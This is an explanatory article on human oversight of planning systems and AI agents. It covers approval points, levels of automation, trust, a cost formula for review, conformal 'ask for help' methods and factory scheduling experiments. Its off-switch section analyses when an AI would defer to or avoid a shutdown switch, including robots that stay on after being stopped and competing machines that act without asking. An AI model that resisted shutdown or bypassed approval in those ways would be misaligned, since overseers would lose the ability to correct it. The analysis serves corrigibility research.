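# Human oversight of autonomous systems that plan: what keeping a person in the decision does to plans, schedules and trust

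## Planning systems and the places a person can take in them

Human oversight of an autonomous planning system means that a person can set the system's aims, change or approve its plans, or stop it partway. At the centre of such a system is a planner, a program that chooses and arranges tasks to reach a goal, given a model of the situation. Planners schedule factory work, direct fleets of drones and help plan the daily activities of Mars rovers. AI agents are a newer case. They plan with a language model and act through software tools over many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing code and saving the result to a file.

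The case for combining people with automated planners is old. In *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005) wrote that planning by large teams of experts is slow, costly and error-prone, and scales poorly, while automated planners are hard to fit into the way people work. They acknowledged that few systems combining the two had reached practical use. How well such a combination works depends largely on where in the process the person enters and what they know that the planner's model lacks.

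### What a planner does

A planner needs a goal, such as three finished parts or a gate for every flight. It needs constraints, which rule plans out. For example, a robot can hold only one part at a time, or the glue must dry before the lid goes on. It also needs a model of the tasks, who can do them and how long they take. Finally, it needs an objective, the quantity it uses to rank the plans that satisfy the constraints. Plan quality is how well a plan meets its goal by a measure of this kind, which differs from study to study.

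Planning involves two kinds of decision. Task allocation assigns each task to a person or machine, and sequencing then sets the order and timing of the tasks. A common objective for both is to minimize the makespan, the time from the start of the first task to the end of the last. The makespan depends on when the last person or machine finishes, so speeding up the others does not by itself shorten it.

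For example, a person and a robot might share three tasks. The person needs 2 minutes for task A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The robot needs 5 minutes for each. Both start at the same time, each does one task at a time, and they can do the tasks in any order. There are eight possible allocations, few enough to check by hand.

| Robot does | Person does | Makespan in the model (minutes) | Expected makespan if the robot often drops C (minutes) |
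|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B | 6 | 10.5 |
| B | A, C | 8 | 8 |
| A | B, C | 10 | 10 |
| A, B | C | 10 | 10 |
| A, C | B | 10 | 15 |
| B, C | A | 10 | 15 |
| nothing | A, B, C | 12 | 12 |
| A, B, C | nothing | 15 | 20 |

On the model's figures, the best plan gives C to the robot, which finishes after 5 minutes, while the person finishes after 6. But suppose the person has worked beside this robot and knows that it drops C half the time, which adds 10 minutes. Then half the runs take 6 minutes and half take 15, so the expected makespan is 10.5 minutes. The model's second-choice plan, in which the person does A and C and the robot does B, is better because it takes 8 minutes every time.

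Whether overriding the original plan saves time depends on how often the robot drops C. With a drop probability of *p*, the plan has an expected makespan of 6 + 9*p* minutes, which reaches 8 when *p* is 2/9, or about 22%. If the robot dropped C one time in ten, the expected makespan would be 6.9 minutes, and overriding the plan would add about a minute per run on average.

The order of the tasks made no difference here because no task had to wait for another. It would matter if C could not start until A was finished, with the robot still doing C. If the person does A first, the robot starts C at minute 2 and finishes at minute 7. If the person does B first, A is finished at minute 6 and the robot finishes C at minute 11.

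The planner in this example found the best plan for its model, but nobody had put the drops into the model. In a paper for the 2005 workshop, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens listed reasons for such gaps. The modellers may not think of a feature until they see a "solution" that violates it. The modelling language may be unable to express it. Or the feature may be so specific that writing out all its variants would be impractical. They suggested that every field arguably has such gaps. Preferences are also left out when the objective has no term for them.

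AI agents have the same problem. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which a person and a team of software agents plan and carry out computer tasks together. In its example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. A reasonable plan would be to look on Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. The request is clear, but the plan can still be wrong because the agents lack a fact that only the user has.

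### Where a person can enter

A person can first take part when the goals are set. They see the problem before there is a plan and can change what counts as success. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the example of assigning airport gates. When staff prepare a master schedule, they assume that every flight lands on time and want a gate for each. On the day itself, as delays come in, they want to absorb the changes while disturbing the master schedule as little as possible. The best plan for the same airport therefore changes with the goal. An AI agent usually gets its goal as a sentence or two of ordinary language, which may be ambiguous, so the lead agent in Magentic-UI asks the user a question before planning if the request looks unclear.

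A person can also add constraints after seeing the planner's rules or a draft plan that breaks an unwritten one. In the three-task example, the person only has to add "The robot must not do C", and the planner runs again and finds the 8-minute plan by itself. Magentic-UI has a standing constraint of this kind, a list of websites that the agent may visit. The agent needs the user's permission to visit any other site.

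Editing goes further by letting the person move, rewrite, add or delete steps in a draft plan. This gives the person more freedom but less protection, because a hand edit bypasses the search. Someone who takes C back from the robot gets the 8-minute plan if they hand over B, but a 10-minute plan if they hand over A. Mozannar and colleagues chose to write plans as lists of steps in plain language, which people can easily read and change, rather than as computer programs, which could express more complicated plans. After each edit, their system drafts an updated plan and shows it to the user, until the user accepts.

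Approval is a narrower role, in which the person can only accept or reject a finished plan or a single action that the system is about to take. Kirkpatrick and colleagues recommended a final human approval wherever the stakes are high. Magentic-UI asks for approval at two levels. The user must first accept the plan, and then a filter determines which actions need approval as they come up, using labels that developers assign to each type of action in advance. The system asks before actions labeled always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those labeled never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model judges whether to ask. The filter greatly reduces the number of questions, but it also means that a program decides which ones the person gets. Too many questions cause approval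 fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request.

Once the plan is running, a person can watch its progress and the current action, and can pause, redirect or take over. In Magentic-UI, the user sees the agent's web browser live and can take control of it at any moment. The agent can also interrupt the user, but the designers told the lead agent to ask for help only after trying the other agents. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, advises against asking anyone to do nothing but monitor for more than 20 minutes at a time, because attention has slipped within that span in laboratory studies. The person's options also shrink as the work goes on, and after the robot has dropped C, they can only limit the damage.

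The last point at which a person can take part is review afterwards, when they see the result and the record of how the system reached it. They can reject the result, ask for more work, or change what happens next time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Some of them changed the plan only after the system had produced its first final answer, so for them review was a late round of planning. Review cannot take back a payment or mend a broken part, but it can correct the model. Once the robot's drop rate is entered, tomorrow's plan gives C to the person without anyone having to step in.

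### In the loop, on the loop, and sharing the initiative

A human is in the loop if the system must wait at set points for a person to decide, for example by giving approval. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, for example with a stop button. A human is out of the loop if the system runs with no one in a position to decide or step in. Someone who sets the goal in the morning and reads the results at night is out of the loop in between, however much those two acts shape the outcome.

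Not everyone uses these terms so strictly. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label with little content, and cites a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level". It attributes part of the confusion to two different kinds of loop. In an information loop, the person receives information, while in a control loop the person's instructions change what the machine does. Someone who gets every status message but can't act on it is only in the information loop. The paper favours dropping the metaphor altogether for decision systems. That seems to go further than necessary, since the terms work well enough once a writer states who must act and what happens if nobody does.

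Supervisory control is the older engineering term for an arrangement in which a machine with its own sensors and computer makes decisions for limited periods and under limited conditions, while a person monitors it, occasionally takes the controls, and reprograms it when necessary. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Like the points of entry, these functions run from before the work starts until after it ends, but they add diagnosis, which is easy to overlook. A person who sees the robot stop has to work out why before intervening can help.

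In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the planner build the plan together, and each can propose and change parts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues required that the contributions interleave and converge on one solution to one problem, and that the two sides contribute different things. A planner that produces a complete schedule for a person to approve fails the first requirement. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also complained that the field lacked agreed measures of progress, and that most evaluations had set out to show that such systems *can* help, which leaves open when and how much they help.

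### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known way of describing how much a machine does by itself comes from work on undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. Later authors changed the wording. The version that the FAA printed in 2003 runs, in paraphrase and from the bottom up:

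1. The system gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out an action if the person agrees.
6. It carries out an action unless the person objects within a set time.
7. It acts, then reports.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if the system itself determines that a report is necessary.
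10. It acts without any human part.

The small step from level 5 to level 6 has a large practical effect because it reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If the person in the three-task example is away from the bench when the plan comes up, the robot waits at level 5 but picks up C at level 6. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends going no higher than level 4, where the system only makes a suggestion.

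Later scales were shorter. Endsley and Kiris (1995) used five levels, according to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation. The levels differ in whether the system suggests, acts with the person's agreement, acts unless the person vetoes it, or acts alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also has five levels, named after the user's role. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the plan directly and can take over the agent's work. A consultant comments on the plan, and the agent revises it. An approver can see the plan, but the agent does not wait for comments and turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability,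 so developers can require even a very able agent to consult its user before every action. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, has adopted these five levels.

A single number on any of these scales does not show which decision the person shares. For example, two factories could both be at level 5. In one, the worker approves the allocation of tasks and the planner orders them freely. In the other, a manager has fixed the allocation and the worker approves only the order. A worker who knows about the dropped parts can use that knowledge in only one of these factories. Magentic-UI would be hard to place on any of the scales because it waits for approval before uploading a file but scrolls a page without it.

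Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a partial remedy by distinguishing four stages at which a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. On the factory floor, a camera might time every task without human help, software might turn the timings into estimates, a person might have to approve the planner's allocation, and the robot might then move by itself. Giving a level for each stage is far more informative than giving one number for the whole system, but the model still puts the choice of goal, the allocation and the sequence in one stage, selecting a decision.

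Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a single ladder of autonomy hides what matters most for the usefulness and risk of AI agents. They would ask separately what an agent has permission to change, how long its tasks and credentials last, and how directly its actions reach the outside world. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. An example from Feng and colleagues likewise suggests that an agent's level is not a reliable guide to its risk. An agent that can earn money entirely alone sits at their top level, and one that needs a single simple approval to do so sits a level lower, yet the risks are similar. For a system that plans, it is therefore more useful to say which decision a person takes part in, and at what point, than to quote a level.

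### Awareness, trust and reliance

How well a person can use a point of entry depends partly on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. For the worker at the bench, this involves seeing the robot reach for C, recognising the task as one it tends to fumble, and expecting a delay. The FAA warns that long stretches of automation can weaken this awareness and manual skill, and recommends regular periods of manual control.

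Trust is a person's attitude that the system will do what is needed. Reliance is how the person acts on the system's plan, whether by accepting, changing or ignoring it. The two often go together, but not always. A worker may distrust the plan but accept it because the line is waiting, or trust it but change it to avoid a dull task. According to the FAA, relying too much on automation leads to two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, or they follow its advice without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it.

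Calibrated trust means trusting the system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) argues that calibration matters more when a machine proposes decisions or carries them out than when it gathers or analyses information, because the person then has to comply or refuse. In the three-task example, calibrated trust means relying on the robot for B but not for C, a distinction that no overall opinion of the robot can express. People can easily lose this distinction after a failure, when trust tends to fall suddenly and recover slowly. A worker who reacts to a dropped part by taking back all three tasks will need 12 minutes, longer than the 10.5 expected from the flawed plan.

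## When a human check improves a plan: the theory

A person who checks a plan may repair a bad one or spoil a good one, and the check takes time either way. Experiments have to measure how often each happens, but we can work out beforehand which quantities determine whether a check is worthwhile and roughly how large they must be. Organisations may also want a person to approve a plan for a separate reason, so that somebody is accountable for the result.

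### The argument from missing knowledge

The usual argument for a human check has four premises:

1. The planner's model omits something that matters.
2. The person knows it.
3. The person notices the problem in time.
4. The person's changes do less harm than they prevent.

Almost every model omits something. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) noted that even a robot with exactly the right goals could choose a disastrous course of action because it lacked a fact that the person had. But a human check can improve the plan only if the omission changes which plan is best. If the robot in the three-task example drops part C only one time in ten, the planner's schedule is still the best one despite the omission.

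A gap in a machine's model can make a human check necessary and can also make the machine more likely to overrule it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) analyses a robot that estimates what its owner wants and can disobey an order that conflicts with the estimate. The robot obeyed less than it should have when its model lacked features that mattered to the owner, and it obeyed more when the model included irrelevant ones.

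The person may also lack relevant information. A dispatcher who sees a drone take a longer route may know that the shorter one is clear, or may not have seen the weather data that the planner used. The two cases look the same to the dispatcher. If the planner has all the dispatcher's relevant information and more, the dispatcher's correction can help only when the planner has used that information badly.

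Even a person who knows the fact must apply it in time. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE review of research on failure detection, describes how Curry and Gai split the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. Operators make errors at any of these steps when they misunderstand how the system works. Automation can make this worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator that designers had hoped to eliminate. The designs that concerned Bainbridge leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the machine can't handle.

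The premise that changes do more good than harm has drawn the most direct attack. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the system's advice least when it would help them most. It proposes that people who recognise this weakness commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That is good advice if the software does better than the person on hard cases. It does not suit the worker who knows that the robot drops parts, because the planner lacks that fact however well it handles hard cases.

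### The arithmetic of review

A short formula puts the premises together:

Net value of a review = *q*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *q*)·*f*·*H* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the plan is bad, *d* is the chance that the reviewer repairs a bad plan, and *L* is the loss a repair prevents. *f* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good plan, *H* is the harm that results, and *c* is the cost of the review itself. Gaps in the planner's model raise *q*, while the reviewer's knowledge and alertness raise *d*.

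Review has a positive net value when *q* exceeds the break-even point, (*f*·*H* + *c*) / (*d*·*L* + *f*·*H*). The figures below are illustrative and not based on measurements. The base case has *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1, *L* = *H* = 100 and *c* = 2, and every other row changes one number.

| Case | Review pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Base case | 0.20 |
| Review is free (*c* = 0) | 0.17 |
| Reviewer repairs every bad plan (*d* = 1) | 0.11 |
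| Reviewer never spoils a good plan (*f* = 0) | 0.04 |
| Reviewer repairs one bad plan in ten (*d* = 0.1) | 0.60 |
| A bad plan loses ten times as much (*L* = 1,000) | 0.024 |

Making the review free makes little difference here. Most of the plans a reviewer sees near the break-even point are good, so keeping the reviewer from spoiling good plans matters more than having them catch every bad one. The stakes matter most, and a reviewer who gets in the way of routine work may be well worth having when a bad plan could wreck the machine.

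Under the formula, a useful check can become harmful if the planner improves and the reviewer stays the same. In the base case, review gains 6 units per plan if 30% of plans are bad, but loses 6 units per plan if a better planner reduces that share to 10%.

The repair rate *d* is easy to overestimate because a repair requires detecting, identifying and correcting the problem. If a reviewer succeeds at each step 80% of the time, *d* is only about 0.51. A reviewer also can't freely raise *d* without raising *f*. Someone who changes anything that looks odd might repair 70% of bad plans but spoil 30% of good ones, which raises the break-even point from 0.20 to 0.32.

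Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the prior chance of a failure, and the harm or benefit that results from wrong and right decisions. Comparing the two by the same measure is useful because a reviewer's mistakes are hard to judge without knowing what the machine would have done.

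Average rates can still mislead. Suppose half of all bad plans lose 20 units and half lose 180, so the average loss is still 100. A reviewer who repairs all the small mistakes and none of the large ones still has a *d* of 0.5, but saves an average of 10 units per bad plan instead of the 50 the formula gives. Review then breaks even only when 60% of plans are bad. If Himmelreich is right that people misjudge the difficult cases, and if those cases also lose the most, we should expect this pattern.

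### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in studying when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. The robot aims to make *U* as large as possible, but the person knows *U* and the robot has only a probability for each value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

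A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of *U*, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that does not wait must make one choice for all those values and gets max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth more whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. For the same reason, free information cannot make a decision worse on average if the decision-maker uses it well.

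Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether *U* is positive or negative, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. That limit equals the probability that the action is bad, as it does whenever the two outcomes are equally large and the action is more likely to be good than bad. If the planner is right 95% of the time, the person would therefore have to be wrong less than 5% of the time for deferring to be better. The review formula gives the same answer. With *q* = 0.4, *d* = 1 − *e*, *f* = *e*, *L* = *H* = 10 and no cost, the net value is 4 − 10*e*, which is the difference in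 value between deferring and acting.

A constant error rate is harsh on the person, who will probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also modelled a person who errs mostly in unimportant cases. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|·Pr(*C*)

where π(*U*) is the chance that the person allows the action, π′(*U*) is how steeply that chance rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person can tell good actions from bad. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. Their example of a person who should not have the switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch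 Game* (2017) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution and covered any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's best choice turned out to depend on just five statistics.

When the robot is already confident, asking a human adds little, and a few errors can erase the gain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. If the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first 40.5. Neth also notes that the assistant might mishear the answer. In the second case, mishearing 1.3% of answers would be enough to make asking worse than booking without asking.

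Neth also questions whether machines will value information as the proof requires. The proof covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can do better by their own standard if they avoid information that might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real systems will at best approximate it.

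A more pressing problem for systems that plan is that the robot's belief about *U* is part of a model. A robot that assigns no probability to a bad outcome will calculate that it gains nothing from asking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a reply by Carey that makes this kind of objection. MIRI's *New paper* says that the known assurances depend on a whole prior distribution or reward model being right, and that a safer design would depend on much less, such as one small verified module. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people of limited rationality and reaches a compatible result, that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

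Designers cannot fix this by making the machine more uncertain alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the value of the game peaks when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes the robot defer more but choose worse, and the loss grows with the number of actions to choose from. This is a problem for planners, which often choose among thousands of possible schedules.

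*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three more assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that asking the person does not reduce the payoff. (This game belongs to the CIRL family, in which a machine learns what a person wants.) Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1. The robot proposes the bad one and the person presses the switch. The robot then does better to stay on and propose the other action, since 99 rounds remain. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves the problem by letting the person reject one action without ending the game. An approval screen with only "yes" and "stop" has the same defect. Dropping the assumption about asking creates a harder problem. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. In the ±10 case, deferring to a perfect judge gains 4,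 so a question is not worth asking if it reduces the payoff by more than 4.

### When each side has private information

The original game gives the person all the knowledge that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that advantage. In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, which only the person knows. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, which only the assistant can see. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

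| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. A person on version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from agreeing and refuses, while a person on version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and agrees. The pair earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can now infer from the question that the code is modern, and again agrees only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best arrangement has the assistant sometimes act alone, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

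The result depends on the limited communication between the assistant and the person. If the assistant could state the type of code, the person would run it only in the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss. By this logic, showing the reviewer what the planner saw helps more than adding another approval step.

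Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In a variant with three operating system versions, letting the person see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then asks less often. Giving the assistant one more message to send may also reduce how often it defers. How often a system defers is therefore a poor measure of how well the person and the system do together. A person who ignores what the question reveals about the code may even do worse after learning more about the computer. All these results assume a single round and leave out the burden of answering, which made constant asking impractical for the household robot.

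In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines still defer to a human when there are several of them. Competing machines may not, because one that expects its rival to act without asking has a reason to do the same.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) handles private information by making deference an objective in its own right instead of deriving it from the calculation. Its design gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order, with deference ranked above doing the task well. The agent in the file example would then wait for approval even if it lost the extra 0.75 by waiting. This protects the person's control, but the reason for the check is no longer that it improves the plan.

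### Asking only when unsure

In the base case of the review formula, suppose that 10 of 100 plans are bad. Reviewing all 100 loses 6 units per plan, or 600 in total. If a signal picks out 15 plans, of which 6 are bad, reviewing only those gains 12 units per plan, or 180 in total. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, and the result improves because the review is limited to plans where a second opinion is most likely to help.

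The oldest method for deciding when to ask a person sets two probability thresholds. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft prototype from the 1990s that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar without asking. Each option had one value if the user wanted to schedule something and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest average value, weighted by the estimated probability.

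Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it open and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants it open and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7 in the same two cases. The system should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar open is below 0.375, open it if the probability is above 0.875, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a needless question is worth 0.5 instead of 0.7, the system should ask only between 0.5 and about 0.83.

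Such thresholds work only if the probabilities are sound, and language models are prone to stating wrong answers with confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Their system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. It works as follows:

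1. **Calibration set.** The researchers collect 400 example situations and label the correct next step in each.
2. **Scores.** For each situation, the language model lists four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The score for the situation is 1 minus the confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
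3. **Threshold.** The researchers choose an acceptable failure rate ε, say 15%, and sort the scores from low to high. They take the score at position (400 + 1) × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off for confidence is 0.2.
4. **Prediction set.** In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence at or above the cut-off. With 0.48 for the plastic bowl, 0.41 for the metal one and little for the rest, it keeps two.
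5. **Question.** If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 401 places in the order. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is at least 341/401, just over 85%, and in that case the correct option is in the set. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly off, because a poor model leads to a lower cut-off and more questions. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold slightly so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they scored each whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

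The guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, so it does not ensure the same success rate on the tasks the robot does alone. Suppose that a robot with an 85% success target asks for help in 60% of tasks and acts alone in 40%. If all the failures fell among the tasks it does alone, 37.5% of its unsupervised actions would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration examples, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person knows the right answer when the planner does not and gives it.

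In the original tests, with Google's PaLM 2 as the planner and a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help. It needed a person at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. KnowNo asked for 10% to 24% less help than the simpler methods the team compared it with. In a kitchen task, replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 raised the share of cases needing help from 67% to 86%, while the plans still met the target. Today's models are far more capable, so those help rates are a poor guide to current robots, but the ranking argument is unaffected.

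Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and loosen the assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so the robot asks less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates its sets to include every suitable option, so the robot asks about all the plausible readings of an instruction instead of guessing one.

Long tasks are harder because each action changes the situations that follow. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption that examples are similar is less plausible over many steps. *INSIGHT* (2025) studied models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, and found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the problem of long tasks by setting the asking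 threshold from complete runs, based on whether the robot finished the job rather than whether each action looked certain.

*ENCP* (2026) shows most clearly what a robot gains by asking for help. In a simulated test of robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, ordinary conformal prediction included the right move in its set of options only 85.4% of the time, against a target of 90%, while the paper's adjusted method reached 96.5%. *ENCP* then varied how readily the robot asked for help.

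| Ask rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

Raising the ask rate from 32.3% to 68.7% more than doubled the number of questions but increased the success rate by less than 8 percentage points. The helper was a program that had the full map and never made a mistake, so these gains are upper limits on what a person could add.

None of these sets accounts for how serious a mistake would be. A single failure rate counts a wrong scroll and a deleted folder equally, but the break-even point in the review formula fell from 0.20 to 0.024 when the loss grew tenfold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) addresses this gap by testing whether language-model agents weigh their confidence against stated costs when deciding whether to hand a case to a person, and by training them to match the best policy.

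How the person will respond to the robot's question is also uncertain. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that a guarantee about a set's coverage has no clear connection to the goals and strategies of whoever uses it. A list of two bowls does not show the person which is more likely to be right, or why the robot hesitated. If a robot with an 85% target asks in 60% of tasks and gets a wrong answer to one question in ten, its guaranteed completion rate falls to 79%.

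## Factory experiments: who should assign the work

In the review formula, a person can lower the value of a plan by making it worse or by taking time over it. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, measured both effects in a laboratory version of a factory. They varied how much of a team's work one person allocated and asked people which arrangement they liked best.

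### Sixteen tasks for three workers

Each team fetched eight kits of parts and built them into a Lego model. Fetching a kit meant checking its parts at an inspection station and carrying it to the build area. The participant could fetch and build. A PR2, a research robot on wheels, could only fetch, and took two minutes per kit. An experimenter played a human assistant, who could fetch and build but did not help with the planning.

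Every participant went through three trials, which differed in who allocated the 16 tasks:

- The participant allocated every task.
- The participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot allocated every task.

The robot did the sequencing in all three trials, so the comparison is only about allocation. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers used each of the six possible trial orders equally often.

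Several constraints made the scheduling hard. Nobody could build a kit before someone had fetched it. Only one worker at a time could use a station, and the three workers who could fetch had to share two inspection stations. The team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and had to complete one particular kit before starting to fetch another. Three workers could do each fetch and two could do each build, which makes 3⁸ × 2⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible allocations before considering the order, compared with eight in the earlier three-task example.

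### How Tercio makes a schedule

The robot planned with Tercio, a scheduling program from the same research group. Finding the very best schedule under constraints like these becomes impractical even for problems of modest size, so Tercio looks for a good one by alternating between allocation and sequencing:

1. It takes in the constraints, the location of each task, and the shortest, longest and expected time that each worker needs for it.
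2. It finds the allocation that best balances the expected work, ignoring the order.
3. It puts the tasks in order by stepping through simulated time. Before it commits a worker to a task, it tests whether the task can start at that moment given its earlier commitments. If the test can't guarantee this, it tries the next available task.
4. If the makespan is too long, it takes the next-best allocation and puts that in order.

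In the experiment, Tercio ran this loop 25 times and kept the best schedule. It needs the loop because a well-balanced allocation can still leave workers queueing for the same station, and this shows only once the tasks have been sequenced. When participants had allocated some or all of the tasks, Tercio kept their choices fixed and planned around them.

Gombolay and colleagues describe the balancing step both as minimizing the largest workload and as maximizing the smallest, which are not equivalent. In the three-task example, minimizing the largest workload gives C to the robot, for a makespan of 6 minutes. Maximizing the smallest gives the robot A and B, so that each side has at least 6 minutes of work, but the makespan is then 10 minutes. Trying many allocations and comparing the finished schedules gives some protection against such a bad choice.

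The finished schedule fixes the order of the tasks but leaves some freedom in their timing, so people can work faster or slower than expected. During the trials, Tercio texted each team member when they could start their next task. *LASER* (2026), a paper on scheduling robots that build with timber, cites Tercio as a way of handling crowded workspaces and deadlines when there are many tasks.

### What the participants' allocations cost

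Before the trials, the researchers timed each participant on all eight kits. Participants who allocated tasks received the expected time for every worker on every task and wrote their choices on paper. The averages below are in seconds. Assembly time is the makespan, and the totals are sums of the two averages.

| Who allocated | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
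| Participant chose own tasks, robot did the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

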